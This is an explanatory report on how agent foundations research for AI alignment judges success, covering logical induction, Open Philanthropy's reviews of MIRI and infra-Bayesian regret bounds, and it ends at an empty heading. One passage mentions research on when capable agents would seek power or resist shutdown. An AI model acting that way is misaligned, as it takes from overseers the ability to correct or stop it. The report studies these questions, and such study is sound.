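# What counts as success in the theory of agents for AI alignment

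## What theorists of agents study, and four ideas of success

Agent theory is mathematical and conceptual research on agents, done for the sake of AI alignment. Most of the people who do it call it agent foundations. In this literature, an agent is a system that models its surroundings and chooses actions that lead to particular goals. A person planning a journey is an agent, and the chess computer Deep Blue was one in a narrow sense, since it modelled only a chessboard. The word has lately been used for commercial software too. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes an ordinary process, which executes a program, from an agent, which pursues a goal, and this is close to the theorists' own distinction.

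Alignment is the problem of building highly capable AI systems that produce the outcomes their makers want and no others. Agents matter because a system that plans well will competently pursue even a slightly wrong goal. Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, traces the risks that concern her to systems that build sophisticated models of the world and plan with them, and she expects the remedy to be a system of the same kind with better goals. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, instead want a powerful AI that is not an agent. They still have to define agency in order to exclude it, and they divide it into intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness.

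The tidiest model of an agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised and from which Kosoy starts. AIXI begins in ignorance and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule as it observes its environment. It gives more weight to simpler hypotheses about that environment, so a hypothesis whose shortest description is *n* bits long gets a weight of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. Then it takes the actions with the highest expected utility. AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer can run it. It also stands outside the world it acts on, like a person playing a video game. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems that arise when the agent is part of the world. Such an agent has to fit its model of the world into a part of that world. It also has to reason about itself as a physical object, with parts that someone can modify and that may work against each other. Much of agent theory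 is an attempt to repair the idealised model so that it covers agents of this kind.

### Why theory first

People can build powerful AI without such a theory, and these researchers see that as the problem. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of agent theory began, draws a comparison with evolution in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018). In his account, evolution produced brains without any model of what it was doing, and those brains pursue things that merely went along with genetic fitness in the past, which is why humans invented birth control. Engineers who train a large network by gradient descent (small repeated corrections that improve its score) might likewise get a capable system whose goals are not the ones they trained it for. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which comes from outside the group, similarly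 argues that capability can advance through measured performance, while alignment depends more on clear concepts and well-founded knowledge.

Kosoy adds two arguments. The first is that experiments on current systems don't show how well their results will generalize to larger systems or new environments, unless a theory explains what should stay the same. The second is that proving a design is aligned within a stated mathematical model replaces doubt about a long chain of hunches with doubt about the model's assumptions, which people can inspect. Cryptographers already work this way. Their proofs don't protect a user who chooses a birthday as a password, and Kosoy expects a similar gap between proof and practice for AI.

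Alex Altair writes in *Agent foundations* (2025) that the powerful agents he studies do not exist yet, and that he would not want anyone to build one just to experiment on it. His model is Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936, before anyone had an electronic general-purpose computer. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* makes the same point by comparing MIRI researchers' questions to asking how to fire a cannonball into orbit around a perfectly spherical Earth with no atmosphere. The answer is not enough to fly a rocket, but a rocket engineer who cannot give it is not ready to start. Researchers disagree sharply about whether agent theory can do without experiments, and Altair's critics do not accept the parallel with Turing.

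The field is small and has several programmes. Researchers in MIRI's tradition, including Abram Demski, try to formalise the reasoning of agents that are part of their world. Demski also works on "tiling" agents, asking how a system could modify itself and keep its goals. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims at a mathematical theory of what agents can learn and how fast. John Wentworth and David Lorell, in the natural abstractions programme, look for reasons why different minds should arrive at the same concepts. Others try to prove under what conditions a capable agent would seek power or resist shutdown, and to design training that avoids this. The groups Timaeus and Simplex instead develop mathematics to describe what happens inside existing networks. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the learning-theoretic agenda has about three full-time workers and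 natural abstractions has somewhere between one and ten. These are rough guesses, but with so few people, the only competent judges of a result are often its authors and their friends. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) reports that MIRI has moved away from the area because it grew pessimistic that significant results would arrive in time.

### Four standards

What would count as success? Researchers give at least four answers, and older sciences supply a clear case of each.

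One idea of success is proving a theorem. In 1936 Turing proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether the statement is provable. Others could check the proof without building anything, and no later machine could overturn it. A theorem about agents would be just as secure, but it would hold only for the mathematical object its author defined. Altair concedes that he and his colleagues are still working out which objects are the right ones, so a correct proof could turn out to be about the wrong one.

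A second standard is a confirmed prediction. Einstein's general relativity predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by twice the Newtonian amount, and Arthur Eddington's expeditions measured the bending during the eclipse of 1919. The counterpart in agent theory would be a prediction about what someone will find in a trained network, a neural network whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written design. The attraction of this standard is that it could show the theory to be wrong. The drawback is that the network tested may not be the sort of agent the theory is about.

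Other researchers want a reframing that removes a confusion. MIRI calls this deconfusion, which Soares describes as being able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. Good mathematicians of 1700 struggled to understand how eight plus infinity could still be infinity. Georg Cantor's answer was that two collections have the same size when their members can be paired off with none left over. If you add eight items to the front of an endless list, each old item moves along eight places, and the new list can still be paired off with the old one. A student can now learn in an afternoon what the experts of 1700 could not think about clearly.

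Soares also gives an example of a remaining confusion. Some dangers seem to arise only when an AI system reasons about the real world rather than a game board. A hunter-gatherer who believes in forest spirits surely has a model of the real world, though a wrong one, and a chess program does not, but Soares cannot say precisely what the difference is. An answer would be progress by his standard even without a theorem. This standard is the hardest of the four for an outsider to apply. Soares admits that the case for MIRI's results rests mostly on abstract argument, with few demonstrations, and that most people outside MIRI would probably see no practical interest in them.

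The last standard is that the theory produces a tool engineers can use. In 1950 Richard Hamming published a code that adds three check bits to every four bits of data, so a machine can find and correct any single error among the seven. An engineer can install it without caring about the theory behind it. Public funders tend to ask for something like this. The UK AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory* agenda is to understand what shapes the learning process and turn those factors into "levers of control".

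Few researchers use only one standard. Kosoy wants proofs, but she also treats richness, fit with other bodies of knowledge, explanatory power and practical use as evidence of a good theory, though she considers none of them decisive. A piece of work can also meet more than one standard, as when Cantor both proved theorems and dissolved a puzzle. Disagreements start when work meets one standard but fails another, and people have to decide whether it succeeded.

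### Four arguments, four finishing lines

The fullest attempt to sort this out is Rice and Manheim's *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (2022). "Highly reliable agent designs" is an older name for MIRI's part of agent theory. Rice and Manheim read the published and informal writing on it, consulted people who had stated positions, and found that supporters and critics were often arguing about different things. They distinguish four arguments for doing the research.

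The modest idea of success is incidental utility, meaning that the work produces some useful understanding, whether or not it is the best use of anyone's time. Wei Dai, for example, has defended decision theory as a way to understand how AI systems might fail through flawed decision procedures. Any useful by-product counts as success and more is better, so there is no point at which the work is complete.

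The other three arguments are far bolder. On each of them, this research is the most important kind of safety work, and aligning smarter-than-human AI is impossible without it. According to the deconfusion argument, researchers must become much less confused about minds and agency before they can hope to align such an AI. Success is a state of understanding, reached by degrees, in which they can state the problem properly and notice, explain and fix failures they would otherwise miss. It does not require an exact theory. Rice and Manheim find this argument, or one much like it, in the writings of Soares, Demski, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger, all of MIRI.

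Precise specification and prediction are special cases of deconfusion that do demand an exact theory. By a precise theory Rice and Manheim mean one strong enough to carry further theory on top of it, as an account of individual preferences might carry a theory of markets and then one of recessions. They part over what the theory has to cover. Let *P*(*x*) stand for "we can understand and predict, in a satisfying way, how the advanced AI system *x* will act". Precise specification needs a theory that makes *P*(*x*) true of at least one system:

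∃*x* *P*(*x*)

Prediction needs a theory that makes it true of every system:

∀*x* *P*(*x*)

In the first version, theorists may design a system from scratch and ignore all other designs. They can build it so that its operators know how it reasons and a suspicious expert can be confident that it is aligned. In the second, they must work with whatever anyone builds, including a network whose makers cannot understand its inner workings.

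One well-understood system would be enough for precise specification. No number of successes would quite prove the universal claim, and one system that the theory got badly wrong would count against it. Precise specification is the easier target, but somebody has to build the system in question. If an AI company trains a powerful network by other means, a theory of one safe design doesn't help with that network, whereas a theory that satisfied the universal claim would apply to it directly. We might then learn that the network is dangerous, since *P*(*x*) is about understanding a system, which doesn't make the system safe.

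Wentworth, the only researcher Rice and Manheim name as working towards the prediction goal, compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics. A physicist could in principle calculate the behaviour of a gas from quantum mechanics alone, but in practice nobody predicts much of interest without the higher-level theory. So a theory of agents could be predictive in his sense without letting us predict a network's next output.

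Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who made the prediction argument, although some critics seem to have attributed it to them. Demski has said that he expects people to be able to build agents from the ground up at some point, which is the precise specification view, but he does not claim to be working towards it. So at least part of the dispute over agent theory has been about researchers failing to reach a goal they had not set. The critics also have real objections, chiefly that there is no precise theory of rationality to find, or that finding one would not help. The supporters' case has a weakness too. Rice and Manheim join the three bold arguments with an "or", so any one of them would be enough, provided AI safety matters and safety work on machine learning looks unpromising. A researcher who falls short of one goal can always point to another, so failure is hard to establish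 unless the researcher has said beforehand which goal they were pursuing.

### Paradigms and the choice of cases

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean the shared achievements and standards by which a scientific community chooses its problems and judges the answers. In a preparadigmatic field, which lacks these, schools disagree about what a solution would look like, and each tends to start again from its own foundations. Alex Altair and a colleague, Elizabeth, note in a dialogue on how paradigms form that people often call agent foundations preparadigmatic, which is easy to understand given the four standards of success.

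This report tests the four standards on eight pieces of work: logical induction, infra-Bayesian learning, theorems about power-seeking, finite factored sets, functional decision theory, natural latents, predictions about the insides of trained networks, and the shutdown problem. Each has a stated aim and a definite output, so one can ask whether the output met the aim and who says it did. They come from several programmes, including MIRI's, and each standard applies to at least two of them. They are not a random sample, because unsuccessful lines of research mostly left no result to judge, so the selection probably makes the field look more successful than it is.

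## Logical induction: a proof judged by outside reviewers

Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI published it in September 2016. They wanted to define good reasoning about unproved mathematics and show that a computer program could do it, and they proved that a program can meet their definition. The value of this result is less clear. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from advanced AI, had to assess MIRI's mathematics in 2016 and again in 2017, when deciding how much money to give it.

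### Uncertainty about mathematics

You can know which program a computer is running without knowing what it will print. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives two possible reasons. The program's input may depend on a coin toss you didn't see, in which case you have to look at the coin. Or the program may be working out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and you haven't done the calculation, in which case you only need to think for longer.

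Standard probability theory can handle the coin but not the digit. One of its rules is that if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*. Suppose the digit is a 7. This is a mathematical truth, so it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, and a reasoner who obeys the rule must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The theory therefore only fits reasoners who already know all of mathematics. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed the problem by 1950. Later writers suggested applying the rule only after the reasoner has proved that *A* implies *B*, but this doesn't settle what probabilities the reasoner should hold before finding the proof.

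Any real agent is in this position. An AI system is uncertain about the result of a computation when it predicts what a piece of software will do, or what it will itself conclude tomorrow. Theorists who want to prove things about such a system need a model of reasoning that allows for this uncertainty.

Nobody had agreed on what a solution would look like, so Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that philosophers and logicians had asked for. No method can have all seventeen. For example, a computable method whose beliefs become consistent in the limit cannot also approach certainty about every true generalisation as it checks more instances.

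### Beliefs as prices

Their solution treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and a reasoner who gives the sentence a probability of 50% must buy or sell shares in it at 50 cents. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had used such bets to defend ordinary probability theory, arguing that someone whose beliefs break its rules will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets sure to lose money. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that this test is too strict, because a bookmaker who knows a single mathematical fact that you don't can run a Dutch book against you. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the test but count only bookmakers who can work out their bets reasonably fast.

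The definition goes as follows.

1. A theorem prover runs in the background. By day *n* it has proved a finite set of sentences, *D*ₙ, and the set only ever grows. It might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) whose proof takes at most *n* characters.
2. Each day the reasoner gives every sentence φ a price *P*ₙ(φ) between 0 and 1. Some program must be able to compute these prices.
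3. A trader is a program that produces a strategy each day for buying and selling shares, given the prices so far. It has to do this in a number of steps that is polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, so it can think for longer each day but not exponentially longer.
4. A plausible world on day *n* is any assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that respects the logic of "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with *D*ₙ. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit.

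The logical induction criterion is that no such trader exploits the market. A reasoner whose prices meet the criterion is a logical inductor.

In one market that fails, adapted from an example in the paper, the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 50 cents every day, and the theorem prover reaches a proof on day 10. A trader buys one share a day.

| Day | Shares held | Cash paid | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
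|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| 9 | 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 | +$4.50 |
| 10 | 10 | $5.00 | +$5.00 | +$5.00 |
| 100 | 100 | $50.00 | +$50.00 | +$50.00 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $500.00 | +$500.00 | +$500.00 |

The trader can never lose more than $4.50, and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market. Suppose instead that the price rises to $1 on day 11 and stays there. Each further share then costs exactly what it pays, so the profit stays at $5 and the trader no longer exploits the market. The criterion allows any finite run of mistakes and rules out only errors that a fast program could keep profiting from forever.

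Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the axioms prove that at least one of two sentences is true, but don't prove or refute either one individually. If shares in them cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten of each for $5. Once the prover has shown that at least one is true, those shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

### Why such prices exist

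It isn't obvious that any prices could withstand every trader, since the traders respond to the prices. For example, the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" is true if its price is below 50 cents, so traders should buy it. At 50 cents or more it is false, so they should sell. A trader that switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents leaves no stable price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price makes only a tiny change in the order. Then, between a price at which the trader buys and a price at which it sells, there is always one at which it does neither.

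The logical induction algorithm lists all the polynomial-time traders and gives each a series of fixed budgets to limit its losses. It then combines them into one giant trader, with less and less weight on traders later in the list. On day *n*, it searches for prices at which the giant trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world, so the total gain over all days is at most $1. If any single trader could exploit the market, the giant trader could too, because it contains a scaled-down copy of that trader and its losses from the others are limited. Since the giant trader can't exploit the market, no trader on the list can.

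### What follows, and what it costs

Logical inductors have twelve of the seventeen properties. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the criterion to secure only two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that the other ten follow. This is their main evidence that the criterion captures part of good reasoning. Most of the proofs show that if the prices lacked the property, some trader could get rich.

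One claim is that the price of every sentence eventually settles. If a price kept swinging between below 40 cents and above 60 cents, a trader could buy one share whenever it was low and sell it whenever it was high, making at least 20 cents on each swing and never risking more than 40 cents. Similar arguments show that the settled prices obey the laws of probability, with every theorem at $1 and every contradiction at $0. If the axioms neither prove nor disprove a sentence, its price settles strictly between the two. If its price fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5 and so on, spending no more than a dollar on an unlimited number of shares that might still pay out.

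How soon the prices become sensible matters more than where they settle, and the central result is that they become sensible before a proof is found. For example, a very slow program might always print 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Running it on input *n* would prove the claim for that *n*, but might take far more than *n* days. Even so, the price on day *n* of the claim about input *n* approaches $1 as *n* grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy checking the claims of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was often right without giving proofs. After enough claims have checked out, Hardy has reason to trust new ones long before he can verify them.

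When there is no pattern to find, the prices match the frequencies. If no fast method predicts some sequence of very late digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents. If it stayed at 30 cents, a trader could sell a share, wait until the theorem prover had settled the digit, and then sell another. Over a hundred bets, the trader would take in $30 and pay out about $10.

For agent theory, the most interesting results concern self-knowledge. A logical inductor's prices for statements about its own current prices become accurate, and it comes to defer to its future estimates. Logicians in the 1930s showed that a formal system can't prove itself trustworthy in any strong sense, which makes it hard to design an agent that can modify itself and trust the result. Logical inductors have a weaker, probabilistic kind of self-trust, and they avoid the paradoxes of self-reference because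 of the continuity requirement.

The algorithm needs an enormous amount of computation because it finds its prices by brute-force search. "Logical Induction" describes the running time as "abysmal" but can't give a figure, because the time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders. The paper also proves that no logical inductor can have a computable bound on how long its prices take to become accurate. Suppose you had a formula that took any provable sentence and any level below $1, such as 99 cents, and gave a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that level. You could then search for a proof of a sentence and, at the same time, for a level and a day past its deadline on which the price was still too low. One of the searches would always end, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1. You could therefore decide whether any given sentence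 is provable, which is impossible for essentially the reason Turing gave in 1936.

Nor can anyone direct the algorithm's attention. A mathematician who cares about Goldbach's conjecture has no way to make it concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture.

### What Open Philanthropy's reviewers made of it

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work hard to judge, so it set up an unusually thorough review in 2016. It asked MIRI for its best recent results, preferably by newer staff, and MIRI sent five from the previous eighteen months. Four, including logical induction, were about uncertainty about mathematics. The fifth, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, dealt with how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

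Two of the foundation's technical advisers read each of the four written papers. The advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. None of these eight reviewed logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked the foundation to keep it confidential. MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy officer, and both wrote reviews. Dewey, who also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda as a whole, later set out his doubts about whether such work would apply to real systems.

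Reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was the Fallenstein and Kumar paper, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It also judged, more tentatively, that the agenda had limited potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years.

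MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. If that is right, the review is weak evidence about the quality of the work. But a group that had achieved nothing could make the same prediction, and Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative way to assess MIRI's progress.

Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and instead gave it $500,000 for one year. It made the grant because it was unsure of its own assessment, wanted more people and more approaches in the field, and thought MIRI deserved credit for describing the alignment problem early. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the award to August 2016, so Open Philanthropy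 decided before the logical induction paper came out. MIRI had told Open Philanthropy that this result was more impressive than its older work, and Open Philanthropy reserved judgement until it could read the paper.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as its previous grant. Its first reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. The researcher had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and at least one of the foundation's close advisers rated them outstanding. The foundation had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Its other reason was that it had made several more grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

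MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) fairly presents the decision as a favourable change of mind about MIRI's technical output, but the change was limited. The advisers' views still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, on balance, that the research was valuable, though it had become more confident that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It added that it would not normally make such a grant on the strength of one review. Logical induction therefore won external validation from one well-qualified reader, whose reasons Open Philanthropy did not give in its account of the grant. The result helped MIRI win the grant, but so did MIRI's history and distinctive point of view.

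### How far the result succeeded

As mathematics, logical induction is a success. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account without the proofs, appeared in the proceedings of TARK, an academic conference on rationality and knowledge. It is still open to dispute whether the criterion is the right definition. The ten properties that follow from it are good evidence that it is, but several hold only in the limit, and the authors accept that people may disagree about how well a property is met when it takes so long to hold.

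The same weakness rules out any confirmed prediction. If you change a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, however absurdly, it is still a logical inductor. So no record of a system's past beliefs, however long, could show that the system fails the criterion. The paper does suggest an experiment, which is to choose a narrow domain and a set of very fast traders, find roughly stable prices by gradient descent, and see whether the result learns to respect logical patterns. A failure would be evidence against the method's usefulness in practice, but it wouldn't disprove the theorem.

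The strongest argument for the result is probably that it achieved deconfusion, which MIRI later named as the aim of its research. Before 2016 it was hard to say what made one set of beliefs about unproved mathematics more reasonable than another, because every limited reasoner fails the classical Dutch book test. The criterion gives a clear answer that a reader can understand without following the proofs. It also shows why a reasoner can have accurate beliefs about itself without paradox.

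Some of the confusion remains. A program choosing between two actions has to evaluate what would happen if it took the one it will in fact reject. Because the program is deterministic, this means working out what would follow from a mathematical falsehood. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that logical inductors handle such cases sensibly but have no guarantee that they do. They also say that how the algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent", which leaves room for a better explanation of how to reason one step at a time.

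Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not practical tools. They compare their work to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from which AIXI takes its preference for simple hypotheses. Nobody can run Solomonoff's ideal predictor, but many practical machine learning methods also combine predictors and give more weight to the accurate ones. The hope in 2016 was that logical induction might inspire similar methods for logical questions. The advisers' warning about deep learning has held up in the decade since, because the most capable AI systems are still trained neural networks.

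The theory has been more useful as a starting point for other theoretical work. "Logical Induction" predicted that it would replace the all-knowing reasoner that game theory and economics usually assume. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer published a theory of decision-making in this spirit. Their agent repeatedly tests quickly computable hypotheses about how to earn rewards, and follows the ones that yield the rewards they predict. This extends the approach from beliefs to choices. However, the work belongs to the same line of research, since Demski was a MIRI researcher.

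## Infra-Bayesian learning: success as a regret bound

Vanessa Kosoy objects that logical induction guarantees an agent's beliefs will become accurate but sets no useful limit on how long that takes. It is also about beliefs, whereas she wants to know how well an agent will achieve its goals. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she asks for theorems that give regret bounds, which are numerical limits on how much reward a learner can lose while it finds out what kind of environment it is in. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, is an attempt to prove regret bounds for learners that are too small to represent the world they are in.

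### What the theorems are for

Kosoy makes the same general argument for theorems that cryptographers do, that a proof leaves only the model's assumptions in doubt. She adds that a theory helps even people who never calculate with it. For example, an engineer who knows what heat, work and entropy are will reason better about engines.

She also argues that no part of agency is safe to leave unexplained. An AI that lacks some aspect of agency nobody understands is probably too weak to protect humanity from other, unaligned systems, while an AI that has it contains something its designers can't account for, and since alignment is a small target, they will probably miss. But someone who doesn't expect one AI to protect us from the others, or who thinks the target is fairly large, could leave many of these questions unanswered.

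Kosoy wants regret bounds because they give a guarantee for each environment separately. AIXI, the idealised agent she starts from, does well on average over a huge collection of possible universes, but we live in only one. She takes human history as a hint that such guarantees exist, since evolution selected people for gathering berries and running away from lions, and they turned out to be able to design rockets. Regret bounds also have a practical use, because if an AI is supposed to learn what people value, someone has to check that it can do so from the data available in a reasonable time.

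### Regret

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A learner has *K* arms to choose from. On each of *N* rounds it pulls one and receives a reward between −1 and 1, drawn from a fixed distribution that belongs to that arm. A policy is a rule for choosing the next arm from what has happened so far. If μ* is the average reward of the best arm and *r*ₙ is the reward in round *n*, the policy's expected regret is

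*R*(*N*) = *N*μ* − E[*r*₁ + … + *r*_N]

A regret bound is a function *B*(*N*) such that *R*(*N*) ≤ *B*(*N*) for every environment in a stated class. It is useful if *B*(*N*)/*N* shrinks towards zero, because the learner's average reward then approaches that of the best arm.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy 2024), a master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, gives a textbook example of a regret bound. The UCB algorithm makes an optimistic estimate of each arm's reward and pulls the arm with the highest estimate. The learner then either does well or finds out that the estimate was wrong and corrects it. Its regret is at most 8√(*KN* ln *N*) + 3*K* for *K* arms and *N* rounds. With ten arms, this bound is about 94,000 after a million rounds, or 0.09 a round, and falls to about 0.01 a round after a hundred million. No policy can avoid growth with √*N*, because every policy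 has regret of at least √(*KN*)/10 on some bandit.

### A trap and a password

In a bandit problem, a learner that pulls a bad arm can pull a better one next time. Suppose instead that the learner must choose between two doors and can never go back. In one environment, the left door leads to a reward of 1 per step forever and the right door leads to nothing. In the other, the rewards are swapped. A learner that goes left with probability *p* has an expected regret over *N* steps of (1 − *p*)*N* in the first environment and *pN* in the second, and one of these must be at least *N*/2. Every learner's average regret per step is therefore at least 1/2 in one of the environments, however large *N* is, so no useful regret bound exists for a class that contains both.

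Theorists usually respond by assuming that there are no such traps, which is false in any world where an agent can make a fatal mistake, such as walking off a cliff. Other agents make the problem worse, because they remember what the learner did to them. One of Kosoy's proposals is to give the learner some actions already known to be safe and let it use them to discover others. The learner is then compared only with policies limited to the initial safe actions and those it could discover this way.

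Her other obstacle arises even without traps. Suppose a terminal accepts a password of 20 binary digits, which the learner types one at a time. A wrong password sends the learner back to the beginning. The right one leads to a state that gives a reward of, say, 1 per step for as long as the learner stays there, and nothing else gives any reward. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible passwords, so a learner that tries them in turn needs about 524,000 attempts on average, or 10.5 million keystrokes.

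This looks like far too many for 20 bits of information. Ideally, regret would depend on how much there is to learn, and the whole game has a short description. Suppose the rules take another 80 bits, for a description length of 100. Someone who knew the password could also move between any two states in at most 39 steps. A natural bound to hope for over *T* steps would therefore be √(100 × 39 × *T*), or about 62,000 when *T* is a million. But in a million steps the learner can try only 50,000 passwords, and if all passwords are equally likely, it loses about 976,000 on average. Raising the description length or the 39 steps to some other fixed power doesn't give a valid bound either, because each extra digit adds only one bit to the description and two steps to the longest journey but doubles the number of possible passwords.

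This game doesn't rule out a bound that grows with the number of states, because it has over a million states. But any serious model of the real world has astronomically many, so such a bound would guarantee little there. Kosoy concludes that the trap and the password are problems with the guarantees people ask for, which no agent could meet, however clever.

### When the truth is not on the list

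Her third difficulty may lie in the agent itself. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses and shifts its confidence among them. Most regret bounds assume that the true environment is on the list, an assumption learning theorists call realizability. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a setting as non-realizable when the agent does not or cannot consider the true environment possible at the start of learning.

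A real agent's hypotheses almost never include a full description of its world. To plan with a hypothesis, the agent usually has to be able to simulate it, so its hypotheses must be simpler than it is, while the world contains the agent itself and others like it. If Alice simulates Bob, who is simulating Alice, she never finishes. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a related problem for theorists. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to it, so if Alice adopts that strategy, Bob's assumption about her is false. One known solution gives both players access to the same idealised oracle, which amounts to designing them to be compatible.

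Vinayak Pathak, a learning theorist, questioned part of this reasoning before he became Kosoy's co-author. Suppose a learner has to find out which of two functions is labelling graphs. One gives the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, and the other gives the size of the largest group with no connections between its points. Both are very hard to compute in general, but the learner can tell them apart by submitting a graph of ten points with every pair connected. The first function would return 10 and the second would return 1. A learner can therefore sometimes identify a process that it could never simulate, so the complexity of individual hypotheses doesn't determine how hard learning is. The example doesn't solve the problem of Alice and Bob, because they also have to act well on what they learn.

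Agnostic learning, the standard remedy for non-realizability, makes no assumption about the environment and requires the learner to do about as well as the best of a given set of strategies. This works for many simpler problems, but Kosoy and Pathak report that it usually takes an unmanageable amount of data for agents that act over time.

Infra-Bayesianism's remedy is instead to let hypotheses be incomplete. AXRP (2021), a podcast that interviewed Kosoy, introduced it as a modification of Bayesian decision theory for an environment whose exact form the agent may be unable to consider. A hypothesis specifies some regularities, without having to give a probability for everything, and allows every probability distribution that respects them. These distributions form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case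 expected reward over this set.

Kosoy's thesis illustrates the rule with a puzzle due to Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. You win $100 if you bet on a colour and a ball of that colour is drawn. People usually value red and black equally within each urn, but they will pay less to bet on the second urn. Valuing the colours equally means giving red a probability of 50% in both urns, so a single probability can't explain the difference, but a set of probabilities can. If you think the chance of red in the second urn could be anything from 40% to 60%, a bet on either colour is worth $40 in the worst case, compared with $50 for the first urn.

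One odd consequence of the rule is that you can gain by tossing a coin to choose between bets, whereas a Bayesian never can. If you know nothing about the second urn, either bet is worth $0 to you, since the urn might hold no balls of your colour. But if you toss a coin to decide which colour to back, you win half the time whatever the urn contains, so betting this way is worth $50.

An infra-Bayesian agent can learn the predictable part of its environment without modelling the rest. In another of Kosoy's examples, an algorithm controls a city's traffic lights. One road runs from a residential district to the beach, another runs from the district to the cinema, and a third crosses both. If, say, 800 residents go out each evening on average and 400 drivers use the crossing road, the algorithm can learn these averages. The hypothesis doesn't specify how the residents divide between beach and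 cinema, which depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves.

Suppose each set of traffic lights has a two-minute cycle. If every light is red for one minute and green for one minute, drivers wait 400 minutes in total, however many residents go to the beach and however many to the cinema. Cutting the red light on the beach road to 30 seconds reduces the total to 375 minutes if everyone goes to the beach, but raises it to 525 if everyone goes to the cinema. The infra-Bayesian choice is the even setting, because it has the shortest total wait in the worst case.

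The definition of regret has to change to match. Let a hypothesis *M* assign to each action *a* a convex set *M*(*a*) of distributions over outcomes. The best reward per round that anyone could guarantee, knowing *M* but not what nature will do within it, is

*V*(*M*) = max over *a* of [ min over *P* in *M*(*a*) of E_P[reward] ]

Infra-Bayesian regret over *T* rounds is *T* × *V*(*M*) minus the learner's expected reward when nature behaves in the worst way that *M* permits. Kosoy calls this a weaker notion of regret that we accept in exchange for weaker assumptions. If everyone does go to the beach every evening, the even lights waste 25 minutes a day, which this regret doesn't count.

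The full theory uses mathematical objects more general than convex sets, and its rule for updating them keeps an agent's later choices consistent with its earlier plans. Kosoy considers the theory's treatment of Newcomb-type problems, in which the environment predicts the agent's choice, one of its main results.

### One bound in full

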